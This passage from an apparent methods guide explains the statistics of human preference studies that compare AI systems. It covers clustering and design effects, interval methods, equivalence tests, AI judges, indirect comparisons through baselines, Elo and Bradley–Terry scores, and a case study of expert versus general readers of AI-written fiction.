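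Practice had changed little by the mid-2020s. Of the papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei and colleagues reviewed, none used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and 15% did not report their sample size.

### Judgments that share a prompt

In the invented example, A won 208 of 320 decisive judgments, or 65%. If the 320 were independent, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the 95% interval would run from 59.8% to 70.2%. But the judgments come from only 40 prompts, with about eight on each. If A gives an unusually good answer to one prompt, most of the raters who see it will choose A, so the eighth judgment will add little information to the first seven.

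The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the win rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two judgments on the same prompt. The variance of the sum of m judgments has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each ρ times as large as the variance of one judgment. If the judgments were independent, only the m variance terms would remain. Dividing the full variance by those m terms gives the formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

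Suppose ρ is 0.2, as it would be, for example, if A's true win rate were 86% on half of the prompts and 44% on the other half. The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the 320 judgments carry as much information as 133 independent ones. The interval widens to 56.9–73.1%, which is still above 50%, but the study is less sensitive. With 320 independent judgments, it would have 90% power to detect a true win rate of 59%, whereas with an effective sample of 133, the true rate would have to be 64% for the same power.

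Spreading the same number of judgments over more prompts recovers much of the loss.

| Prompts | Decisive judgments per prompt | Effective sample | 95% interval around 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 133 | ± 8.1 points |
| 80 | 4 | 200 | ± 6.6 points |
| 160 | 2 | 267 | ± 5.7 points |
| 320 | 1 | 320 | ± 5.2 points |

Adding raters to the same 40 prompts helps much less. However many people judge them, the effective sample cannot exceed 40/0.2, or 200. If judging time is the main constraint, it is usually better spent on new prompts than on more votes on old ones. A few prompts still need several raters so that researchers can measure agreement.

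### Judgments that share a rater

Each of the ten raters in the example also contributed about 32 decisive judgments. A rater who likes long answers may favour the same system throughout, so one rater's judgments resemble each other too. Suppose this correlation is only 0.05. When every rater judges every prompt, the two kinds of clustering add up:

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 + (32 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.95

The effective sample falls to 81, and the interval widens to 54.6–75.4%. A small correlation within raters widens the interval as much here as a larger one within prompts, because each rater contributes so many judgments.

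Lee found that clustering made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena data. However, more than 99.9% of prompts there appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there was hardly any clustering by prompt. Lee did not check for clustering among votes from the same person. The result therefore doesn't show that clustering is negligible when ten people all judge the same 40 prompts.

### Intervals that allow for clustering

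*Cluster-robust standard errors* estimate the inflation from the data, so researchers don't have to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for benchmarks with related questions. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. In a preference study, each judgment counts as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The researcher subtracts the overall win rate from every judgment, adds up the remainders within each prompt, squares each prompt's total and sums the squares:

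standard error = (1/n) √( Σ over prompts (sum of remainders)² )

If A's overall win rate is 65%, it would be expected to win 5.2 of the eight judgments on a prompt. If it wins all eight, the difference is 2.8, and its square is 7.8. For eight independent judgments, the squared difference would average 1.8. To allow for both prompts and raters, researchers can calculate the squared standard error once with judgments grouped by prompt and once with them grouped by rater, add the two and subtract the naive squared standard error. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, so it is more trustworthy for 40 prompts than for ten raters.

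*Mixed models* instead assume that each prompt and each rater has its own random tendency to favour one system. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students made blinded comparisons of short stories by different AI models. GPT-5 won 60.0% of 140 judgments against the older GPT-4o. An interval that treated those judgments as independent would run from 51.9% to 68.1% and suggest a clear preference for GPT-5. The study's mixed model, which included effects for both story pairs and raters, gave an interval from 43.4% to 77.5%, about as wide as one from 32 independent judgments. In 12 of the study's 18 mixed models, raters varied more than story pairs did.

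*Resampling*, or the bootstrap, imitates repeating the study. In the invented example, a researcher would draw 40 prompts at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keep all the judgments on each one and recalculate the win rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval accounts only for variation in whatever the researcher resamples. *Video2World* (2026), a test of AI agents that build interactive scenes from videos, had 243 judgments from three raters. It resampled the source videos but not the raters, and noted that the intervals apply only to those three raters.

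Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resample both items and raters. This requires an identifier that follows each rater across items, which many datasets lack. The identifier takes little effort to record but is very hard to reconstruct later. Resampling three or ten raters gives only a rough idea of how another group would vote.

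*Exact intervals* are useful for very small samples, where the usual formula fails. If A wins nine of ten judgments, the usual formula gives a range from 71% to 109%. An exact interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. It still assumes independence, so researchers should not apply it to 320 clustered judgments, but they can apply exact methods to whole raters. If nine of the ten raters chose A more often than B and the other chose B more often, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.021. This test ignores how strongly each rater leaned, but it does not treat one person's 32 judgments as if they came from 32 people.

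### Several criteria

Researchers who test five independent criteria at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false positive when the systems are equal on all five. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each criterion is tested at the 1% level. Detecting a 60% win rate with 90% power then takes 372 independent decisive judgments per criterion, up from 263 at the 5% level. This correction tends to be stricter than necessary because answers on different criteria are usually correlated.

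Naming one main criterion in advance avoids the extra judgments needed to test several. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) is a blinded study in which evaluators compared answers on five dimensions. It treats the p-values from its primary analysis as central and the many others as robustness checks.

The short-story study reports 18 intervals, covering five qualities and an overall preference for each of three matchups, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Five exclude 50%, whereas about one would by chance if there were no real differences, so some of the preferences are probably real. GPT-5's 70.7% for provoking emotion is a good candidate, with an interval from 58.4% to 83.3%, but its 65.0% for engagement at a higher reasoning setting is a poor one because that interval starts at 50.1%.

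### Stopping early

Checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are significant raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance for one. With three evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall risk is about 11%.

Researchers can test for a significant result before all the ratings are in if they plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, simulated this with 4,004 past comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 1,200 human ratings. With three planned checks, a result had to reach p < 0.0221 at any one of them to count as significant. This design matched the average power of a fixed 1,200 ratings with 990, about 18% fewer.

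Wei and colleagues also tried abandoning a comparison at any check where p was above 0.5. This frees money for more promising comparisons, but some small differences will go undetected. For a small preference study, the savings may not be worth the complication, since each batch would need a balanced mix of raters, prompts and positions. A study that stops because A is ahead also tends to overstate A's lead.

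### An inconclusive result is not a draw

If system A truly wins 55% of the time, a study with 100 independent decisive judgments has only about 17% power, so about five in six such studies would find no significant difference. It would be wrong to report those results as showing that the systems are equally good.

If A wins 35 of 66 judgments, its win rate is 53%, with an interval from 41% to 65%. That range is compatible with a clear preference for B, no preference or a clear preference for A. Calculating the study's power afterwards from the observed 53% adds no information, and Card and colleagues advise against it. A more useful figure to report is the smallest margin the study could have detected reliably, which is 20 points for 66 judgments.

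To support a claim that two systems are equally preferred, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference from a 50% win rate that they consider unimportant, say 5 points. They then test separately whether the win rate is above 45% and whether it is below 55%. Both tests are significant at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%, and the researchers can then call the systems equivalent within 5 points.

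Showing that A's win rate is within 5 points of 50% takes a large sample. If the systems are equal, the study needs about 1,083 independent decisive judgments for 90% power. If A's true win rate is 52%, it needs about 2,380, because 52% is only 3 points from the 55% limit. Widening the limit to 10 points would reduce the number for equal systems to about 271, but few people would regard a 60% win rate as no difference.

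A company that wants to switch to a cheaper system may need only a one-sided test of whether the new system is worse by more than the limit. This takes about 860 judgments if the limit is 5 points and the two systems are equally preferred. An analysis supporting a claim of practical equivalence should usually count ties, because dropping them magnifies a small lead.

### Planning by simulation

Researchers can use simulation to estimate power when a study has ties, clustering by both prompt and rater, and a planned exclusion rule, a combination that a formula for one win rate can't easily handle. Card and colleagues recommend writing a program that generates artificial datasets from assumed values, such as a true win rate of 60% and a given spread across prompts and raters. The program runs the planned analysis on each dataset, and the power is the share of datasets in which the analysis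 correctly finds the preference. Researchers should repeat this for a range of assumptions, since nobody knows the true values in advance.

The formula is still a useful starting point. With eight decisive judgments per prompt and a design effect of 2.4, detecting a 60% win rate takes 631 decisive judgments on 79 prompts. Collecting two per prompt reduces the total to 316 but requires 158 prompts. Neither figure accounts for the same raters judging several prompts, and a simulation that did would probably give higher numbers.

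In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to plan a study of 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. Listeners heard part of the original recording and two computer renderings of transcriptions, then chose the rendering that better matched the recording. Each listener completed 30 trials. The researchers defined power as the probability that a simulated study would recover a stable ranking and a stable top five, and that different methods of combining the votes would agree.

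| Listeners | Judgments | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 76.3% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 87.0% |
| 80 | 2,400 | 92.0% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 94.7% |

Eighty listeners were enough to reach the 90% target, but the researchers aimed for 100 in case some dropped out or answered carelessly. They ended up with 106 listeners and 3,180 judgments, and paid $1,060 in total.

This plan may not be enough to separate two systems with neighbouring ranks. With 276 possible pairs, each pair received only about 12 judgments. Based on their estimated strengths, the top system would beat the second 58.6% of the time. Detecting that preference from direct comparisons alone would take about 350 judgments. The Bradley–Terry model also uses comparisons with the other 22 systems, which helps separate the two, but the order of neighbouring systems can still be uncertain even when the overall ranking is stable.

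### Can automated judges stretch a small human sample?

AI judges are far cheaper than people. In the music study, 1,000 human judgments cost about $333, while 1,000 judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5. But adding AI votes to the human votes can change the result. In the short-story study, an ensemble of AI judges favoured the reasoning-trained model in 98.3% of pairs, while people gave it 55.2% of their votes. Pooling ten AI votes with every human vote would have produced a combined win rate of 94%.

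Checking the judges on other material did not prevent this. The researchers had tuned the ensemble on an older set of stories that differed more in quality, where its scores correlated at 0.644 with average human ratings. Checking judges on the study's own material takes a fair amount of human work. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether AI judges can replace human annotators, models that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100, and the researchers recommend using at least that many. The invented example has only 40 prompts.

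It is safer to use the AI judge only to correct for chance in the choice of prompts. Suppose people judge 40 prompts and the AI judges those and 1,000 others. If the AI favours A less often on the 40 than on the 1,000, the 40 probably suited A less well, and researchers can raise A's human win rate accordingly. A constant bias in the AI cancels out because it affects both of the AI's averages. With a very large set of AI judgments, the number of human judgments needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in human judgments that the AI's judgments predict. An R² of 0.25 would therefore reduce 263 human judgments to 197. An AI that almost always picks the same system, like the story judges, predicts almost none of this variation, so using it would barely reduce the number of human judgments needed.

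*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies and warns that a small pilot may overstate R², leading researchers to collect too few human judgments. Disagreement among raters also limits the gain from automatic scores. Wei and colleagues attributed only 23% of the variance in one set of crowdworkers' translation ratings to differences between the translations. Even a perfect automatic score would have made those ratings only as informative as 1.3 times as many ratings without it.

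*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines AI and human judgments to rank many systems. Its dataset contains more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, each of which was given every pair in both orders. The method first estimates and removes each judge's position effect and finds the ranking pattern that the judges share. It then uses human comparisons to estimate how closely people's preferences follow that pattern. With 20 systems, the simplest version of DIAL estimates one number from the human votes, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates 19 differences in strength.

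The method works well when the AI judges rank systems much as people do. On Chatbot Arena data with 20 models, DIAL's rankings agreed closely with rankings from separate human votes, even with few human comparisons. The ordinary human-only model needed 800 comparisons before it gave usable estimates in every trial. But if the AI judges' shared pattern is wrong, more human votes cannot fix a ranking that must follow it. Cai and colleagues therefore include an adaptive version, which gives the AI judges less weight when they predict human choices poorly. The adaptive version improved as human votes accumulated, while the fixed version hardly changed when AI judgments were scarce.

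DIAL treats the human comparisons as independent, so a small panel would still need to allow for clustering. It also offers no help with the simplest study. According to the theory in the paper, relying on the AI judges' pattern reduces the error only if

n × Δ < (N − 1 − d) / 2

where n is the number of human comparisons, Δ measures how badly the AI pattern fits human preferences, N is the number of systems and d is the number of quantities left to estimate from human votes. With 20 systems and d = 1, the right-hand side is 9, so a modest mismatch is tolerable while n is small. With two systems it is zero. There is only one difference in strength to estimate, and DIAL would estimate it from the human votes alone.

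## Can win rates against different baselines be compared?

A win rate depends on the baseline as much as on the system. Suppose one paper reports that system A beats baseline X 80% of the time, and another reports that system C beats baseline Y 60% of the time. These results don't establish that A is better than C, because neither paper shows how X compares with Y.

In odds, A beats X at 4 to 1 and C beats Y at 3 to 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so the answer depends on the missing link:

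| How often Y beats X | Implied win rate of A against C |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 23% |

As Cattelan points out, researchers can combine the results of two paired-comparison studies only if the studies have at least one item in common. Otherwise, researchers can't tell from the results how the items in one study compare with those in the other.

### When both studies use the same baseline

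If both papers had used baseline X, the odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 would imply that A beats C 73% of the time. Medical researchers often make *indirect comparisons* like this one, for example by combining two trials that each tested a different drug against a placebo. *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* (2012) warns that the method assumes the shared treatment is the same in both trials, and that nobody can check the result without further evidence, such as a direct comparison.

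James Lind Library's *the development of network meta analysis* notes that even patients' response to placebos has varied over time. An AI baseline can vary much more, because a provider may update a model without renaming it, and two teams may run the same model with different settings.

The raters also need to be similar. Suppose A's raters answer at random 30% of the time, which lowers A's win rate from 80% to 71%. If C's raters never answer at random and C wins 75% of the time against the same baseline, C will look better than A even though A is stronger. Ties must also be counted the same way in both win rates.

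### The Generative UI study

*Generative UI*, a study by Google researchers, compared every pair of five formats, so its results show how well indirect comparisons work in practice. One format was the output of the system being tested, which answers a prompt by building an interactive web page. The other four were a page made by a human expert, the top Google search result, a chatbot answer in Markdown (text with headings, lists and tables) and a chatbot answer in plain text. The experts were 18 freelance web developers, who charged $100–130 per page, spent about three to five hours on each and could use AI tools.

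Raters chose left, right or neutral. They saw pages that the researchers had generated in advance, so the system's usual delay of a minute or two did not affect their choices. Blinding could not hide whether an answer was a web page or plain text.

One of the study's two prompt sets has 100 information-seeking requests that the researchers picked by hand, such as "History of tea" and "Which phone is the best?" Two raters judged each pair of results, giving 200 judgments for each pair of formats. The table shows how often the format in each row beat the format in each column, counting each tie as half a win.

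| | Expert | Generative UI | Search result | Markdown | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 62.75% | 87.5% | 99% | 100% |
| Generative UI | 37.25% | – | 77.25% | 92% | 96% |
| Search result | 12.5% | 22.75% | – | 62% | 73.25% |
| Markdown | 1% | 8% | 38% | – | 85.25% |
| Plain text | 0% | 4% | 26.75% | 14.75% | – |

On the other prompt set, which came from LMArena, Generative UI beat the search results 92% of the time, compared with 77% on the first set. The researchers suggest that search results did better on the first set's information-seeking prompts because the two sets contain different kinds of request. A search engine can probably find a good page on the history of tea more easily than one that answers a request written for a chatbot. If one paper had used the first set and another the second, two identical systems could have had win rates of 77% and 92% against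 the same baseline.

### Weak baselines and lost precision

A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so strong systems all have similar win rates against a weak baseline. Suppose system A beats the baseline 98% of the time and system C beats it 96% of the time. Those odds, 49 to 1 and 24 to 1, imply that A would beat C 67% of the time. With 200 judgments for each system, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. If raters compared A and C directly, 200 judgments would usually be enough to detect a 67% preference.

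This saturation also distorts estimates in the Generative UI data. Human experts beat Markdown 99% of the time and Generative UI beat it 92% of the time, which implies that experts would beat Generative UI 90% of the time. In the direct comparison, they won only 63% of the time. The 99% comes from 196 wins, four ties and no losses. If four more of the wins had been ties, the implied figure would have been 81%. The search results are a stronger baseline and give an estimate of 67%, much closer to the observed 63%. Plain text gives no usable estimate because it never beat or tied with the experts, which makes their odds against it infinite.

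A very strong baseline causes the same problem. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had AI judges compare 22 models on 750 prompts, and tried each model as the baseline. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those results did not help rank the others. With one of the judges, the ranking based on o3 correlated at only 0.32 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.58 for the best baseline. They recommend using a middling baseline for large groups of systems and comparing every pair when there are three or fewer.

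Comparing A with C through a baseline X is less precise than comparing them directly, even if X is well chosen. If researchers split a fixed number of judgments evenly between A against X and C against X, each estimate has twice the variance it would have with all the judgments. The variance of the indirect comparison is the sum of these two variances, which is four times that of a direct comparison, so it takes four times as many judgments to reach the same precision. *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* gives the same ratio for medical trials, provided that the variances are equal and both comparisons have the same number of trials. A chain through two baselines involves three comparisons and would take nine times as many judgments as a direct comparison.

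The four-to-one ratio applies to win rates only when all the contests are fairly close. The variance of the estimated log-odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of judgments and p is the win rate, so it grows quickly as p approaches 100%. If A and C are equally good and each beats the baseline 98% of the time, the indirect comparison takes about 51 times as many judgments as a direct one.

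### Do the odds really multiply?

On the information-seeking prompts, Generative UI beat Markdown 92% of the time (odds of 11.5 to 1), and Markdown beat the search results 38% of the time (0.61 to 1). Multiplying these odds gives 7.05 to 1, so Generative UI should beat the search results 87.6% of the time. The observed figure was 77.25%. On the LMArena prompts, the same calculation gives 82%, which is lower than the observed 92%.

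Each of these errors is a little over two standard errors if the judgments are independent. That is weak evidence, because five formats form ten groups of three, and some would show an error this large by chance. The full matrix gives stronger evidence. When one strength per format is fitted to all ten win rates, the remaining errors give a chi-squared statistic of about 49, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 12.6. The statistic would still be about 24 if the two raters on each prompt were counted as one.

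Contests with search results tended to be closer than the fitted strengths imply, perhaps because a search result can be excellent for one prompt and useless for the next. Markdown's win rate over plain text was 85%, above the implied 76%. Both are chatbot answers that differ mainly in formatting.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, contests between similar models were more lopsided than the models' scores implied. For unrelated models, multiplying the odds predicted results well on average. But between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, and between different sizes of one generation they were 1.26 times as large. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

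Thurstone's model offers an explanation. Similar answers share many strengths and flaws, so a rater's impressions of them are more strongly correlated and the better answer wins more consistently. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the data contain only 17 pairs of versions. The multiplier for versions also fell from 1.37 to 1.19 when Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half a win.

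This bias matters most to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between related models to within about 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points because of the bias, however many votes were collected.

### Elo-style scores

Many studies convert their comparisons into scores on the Elo scale from chess. If systems i and j have scores R_i and R_j, the usual formula is

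P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

On the Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means the higher-rated system has odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91%. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, with each score equal to 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the system's strength, plus a constant.

On the information-seeking prompts, *Generative UI* gives human experts 1821.5 points, Generative UI 1727.3, search results 1424.3, Markdown 1385.5 and plain text 1141.4. The usual formula fits some pairs much better than others:

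| Comparison | Score gap | Implied win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against Generative UI | 94 | 63% | 63% |
| Generative UI against search result | 303 | 85% | 77% |
| Generative UI against Markdown | 342 | 88% | 92% |
| Search result against Markdown | 39 | 56% | 62% |
| Search result against plain text | 283 | 84% | 73% |
| Markdown against plain text | 244 | 80% | 85% |

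The exact match in the first row is partly luck. A direct Bradley–Terry fit to the matrix implies a 66% win rate for experts against Generative UI, and about 83% for Generative UI against search results. The second figure is still too high, so the way the researchers calculated the scores does not explain the whole error.

In chess, players gain or lose points after each game:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

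The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast scores change. Updating scores after each game suits players whose skill changes over time, but it makes the final scores depend on the order of the games. If an AI system stays the same throughout a study, the timing of its wins should not affect its score. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena switched to a Bradley–Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once, to get more stable results.

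Like win rates against different baselines, Elo-style scores from different groups of systems are not comparable. Each score table in *Generative UI* has an average of 1500. On the LMArena prompts, Generative UI scored 1736 against the other formats, but the system with its full prompt scored only 1553 against two versions of itself with reduced prompts, because those opponents were stronger.

### Can preferences go round in a circle?

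Raters may prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, a pattern called *intransitivity*. No ranking can represent it, because whichever system comes first loses to another. It can arise when raters care about different things. Suppose three systems rank as follows on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P | Q | R |
| Clarity | Q | R | P |
| Design | R | P | Q |

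In a hypothetical study, a third of the raters care only about accuracy, a third only about clarity and a third only about design. System P beats system Q among the 67% of raters who care about accuracy or design. Q beats R and R beats P by the same margin. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three systems equal strength and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, which is off by 17 percentage points each time.

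In this example, every rater has a consistent order, and the cycle appears only when their choices are pooled. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes the same explanation for cycles in AI models' choices. A single rater who always picks the output that is better on more criteria would also produce a cycle, preferring P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

There is little evidence of such cycles in human preferences between real AI systems. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) presents preference tables based on Arena votes. Among eight image generators, B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% of the time and C beat B 51% of the time. These margins are so small that detecting them reliably would take thousands of judgments. Chance would also produce a cycle among three equally good systems one time in four, because two of the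 eight possible combinations of winners form a cycle.

The same paper found a cycle in a set of models that interpret images, but none in its sets for text and web search. In all four sets, one model beat all the others, so the cycles did not affect first place.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested for inconsistency across 32 models, using 15,001 decisive Arena votes. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The result was weaker when ties counted as half a win (p = 0.06), and no single loop of three models stood out. This is evidence that one score per model does not describe the votes exactly. It does not necessarily mean that preferences form cycles, because even when models have a clear order, the odds of A beating C can differ from the odds of A beating B multiplied by the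 odds of B beating C. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than the Bradley–Terry model.

A small study could easily miss a cycle, so *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test. It assumes that a violation exists somewhere and supports a consistent order only if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough. For the matrix of information-seeking prompts, with ties counted as half a win, the test statistic is about 45, well above the 5% threshold of 4.23. Even allowing for two raters per prompt, this is good evidence that the five formats have a consistent order, although their odds do not multiply.

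### One ranking or the full matrix?

A single ranking is a fair summary if the direct comparisons agree with it and the reader needs only the order. The five formats meet the first condition because each beats every format ranked below it. Errors in the odds can also leave the order mostly unchanged. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected their scores for related models, the order of the 129 Arena models hardly changed.

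However, a ranking can depend on which other systems are in the study. Search results beat Markdown 62% of the time, but Markdown beat plain text 85% of the time, while search results beat plain text only 73% of the time. If the study had included four more plain-text systems with the same win rates, Markdown would have had a higher average win rate than search results. A Bradley–Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would also have ranked Markdown higher, even though raters would still have preferred search results to Markdown 62% of the time.

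A ranking can also average over groups with different preferences. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of 52 models overall but last in comparisons made in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of the variation between groups is probably noise, because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes. Still, a company that serves one language should look at the results for that language if it has enough votes.

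Readers choosing between two systems need the win rate from a direct comparison, especially if the systems are near-copies or produce different kinds of output, such as web pages and text. Five systems form only ten pairs, so a small study can easily publish the win rate, ties and number of judgments for each pair.

Comparing every pair of systems requires many more comparisons as new systems are added. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English that uses an AI judge, instead compares each new system with a fixed set of 20 baselines. The baselines' win rates range from about 2% to 96%, so most new systems will meet some opponents close to their own level. If the researchers replace the set, they give the benchmark a new major version number to show that its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

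## Whose preferences does the result describe?

A win rate depends on the raters as much as on the baseline. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that trained writers clearly rejected a set of AI-written passages that general readers slightly preferred.

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Junot Díaz, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage.

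The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate version further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, excluding the passage to be imitated. Each version wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human passages for that author, giving another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers also served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The 516 general readers came from Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants, and had to be college graduates born in the US or UK. For each pair, three experts and 19 or 21 general readers chose the better-written passage, and the same number chose the passage closer to the author's style. The preregistered study collected 10,920 blinded judgments.

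| Question | AI condition | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: AI win rate | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompting alone | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style | Prompting alone | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

With prompting alone, the overall winner on quality depends on the mix of readers. General readers made 2,850 of the 3,300 judgments, so their preferences largely determine the pooled AI win rate of 53%. Weighting the two groups of readers equally lowers it to 42%.

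The averages also hide differences between models. With prompting alone, experts chose Claude's passages over the human ones 43% of the time on quality, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. General readers favoured GPT-4o and Claude but split evenly on Gemini. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, and its win rate on quality then rose from 19% to 58% among experts and from 62% to 70% among general readers. Part of that increase may be due to the switch from 50 authors to 30.

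### Reading the odds ratios

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). The study's odds ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds. After the model was fine-tuned, experts preferred the AI passage for quality 57.8% of the time, so its odds were 57.8 to 42.2, or 1.37. The human passage's odds were 42.2 to 57.8, or 0.73, so the odds ratio was about 1.87.

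Because one passage wins whenever the other loses, this ratio is the square of the AI's odds:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Read as plain odds, 5.42 would mean that general readers chose AI 84% of the time, but the actual figure is 70%. The paper's "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing mean that experts chose it about 2.5 to 2.7 times as often as AI writing. The first version of the paper seems to mistake an odds ratio for plain odds. For quality with prompting alone, it reports an odds ratio of 1.55 for general readers and a 61% rate of choosing AI. Treated as squared odds, 1.55 gives about 55%.

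### How firm is the experts' reversal?

Experts agreed with each other much more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues report kappas, which correct agreement for chance, of 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and 0.08 to 0.26 among general readers. The highest kappa, for experts judging quality after fine-tuning, implies that two experts chose the same passage about 84% of the time, even though AI won only 58% of the judgments overall. The experts therefore mostly agreed on which AI passages beat the human ones.

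This agreement reduces the effective sample size, so the experts' 58% is less certain than the reported 95% interval of 52% to 64% suggests. For two-way choices, this kappa equals the correlation in the design effect, so the 270 expert judgments carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. That widens the interval to roughly 49% to 67%. Accounting for the use of only 30 AI passages would probably widen it further.

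The researchers had planned a model with effects for both readers and prompts, but it had fitting problems, so they used standard errors that account only for correlation between judgments by the same reader. The general readers' 70% is much more certain, because even a kappa of 0.26 would leave a margin of error of about 5 points. The experts' shift in preference between the two conditions is also too large to be explained this way. It remains unclear whether experts prefer the fine-tuned passages on quality or are close to evenly split.

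### The follow-up and the added readers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's January 2026 follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was only prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures are higher than the main study's 73% and 58% because they count the majority vote of three experts on each pair. The experts, the 240 pairs and the expert kappas are the same, so the follow-up reanalyzes the same expert judgments and is not a replication.

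The follow-up's 131 general readers also match those in the first version of the main study, which the researchers later expanded to 516. With 131 readers, the AI win rate on quality after fine-tuning was about 61%, and general readers seemed to have converged with the experts. That conclusion no longer held with 516 readers, when the win rate was 70% and the gap between the groups was statistically significant.

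If the 516 include the original 131, the added readers must have chosen AI about 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the original group. Both groups judged the same pairs, and chance would not easily produce a difference that large. Two groups of "general readers" from one platform can apparently have quite different preferences, perhaps because they joined at different times or the recruitment changed.

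The follow-up adds evidence about why the groups disagreed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the written reasons readers gave for their choices. General readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and over-explanation, and quoted the text more often.

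The researchers also interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which passages were AI-written. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more original one. The interviews can't show how common such doubts would be among writers in general, because the researchers had sent each writer examples in which AI had won, including ten in which it had beaten the writer's own work.

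### Why do raters disagree?

Low agreement between raters has several possible causes, which call for different responses. Careless raters add noise, so researchers should improve the instructions or the checks. If the outputs are nearly identical, even careful raters will guess, and the right conclusion may be that the difference hardly matters. If raters have different tastes, the disagreement is a finding to report.

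Even within one study, agreement between raters can vary greatly with how close the outputs are in quality. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), raters compared AI systems' replies in conversations about dementia care. Kappa was 0.78 when the system being tested was compared with a much weaker model, but 0.43 when it was compared with GPT-5.4. The raters' written reasons for the close comparisons showed that they had different priorities. Raters with different priorities may all reject a poor reply and disagree only when both replies are good.

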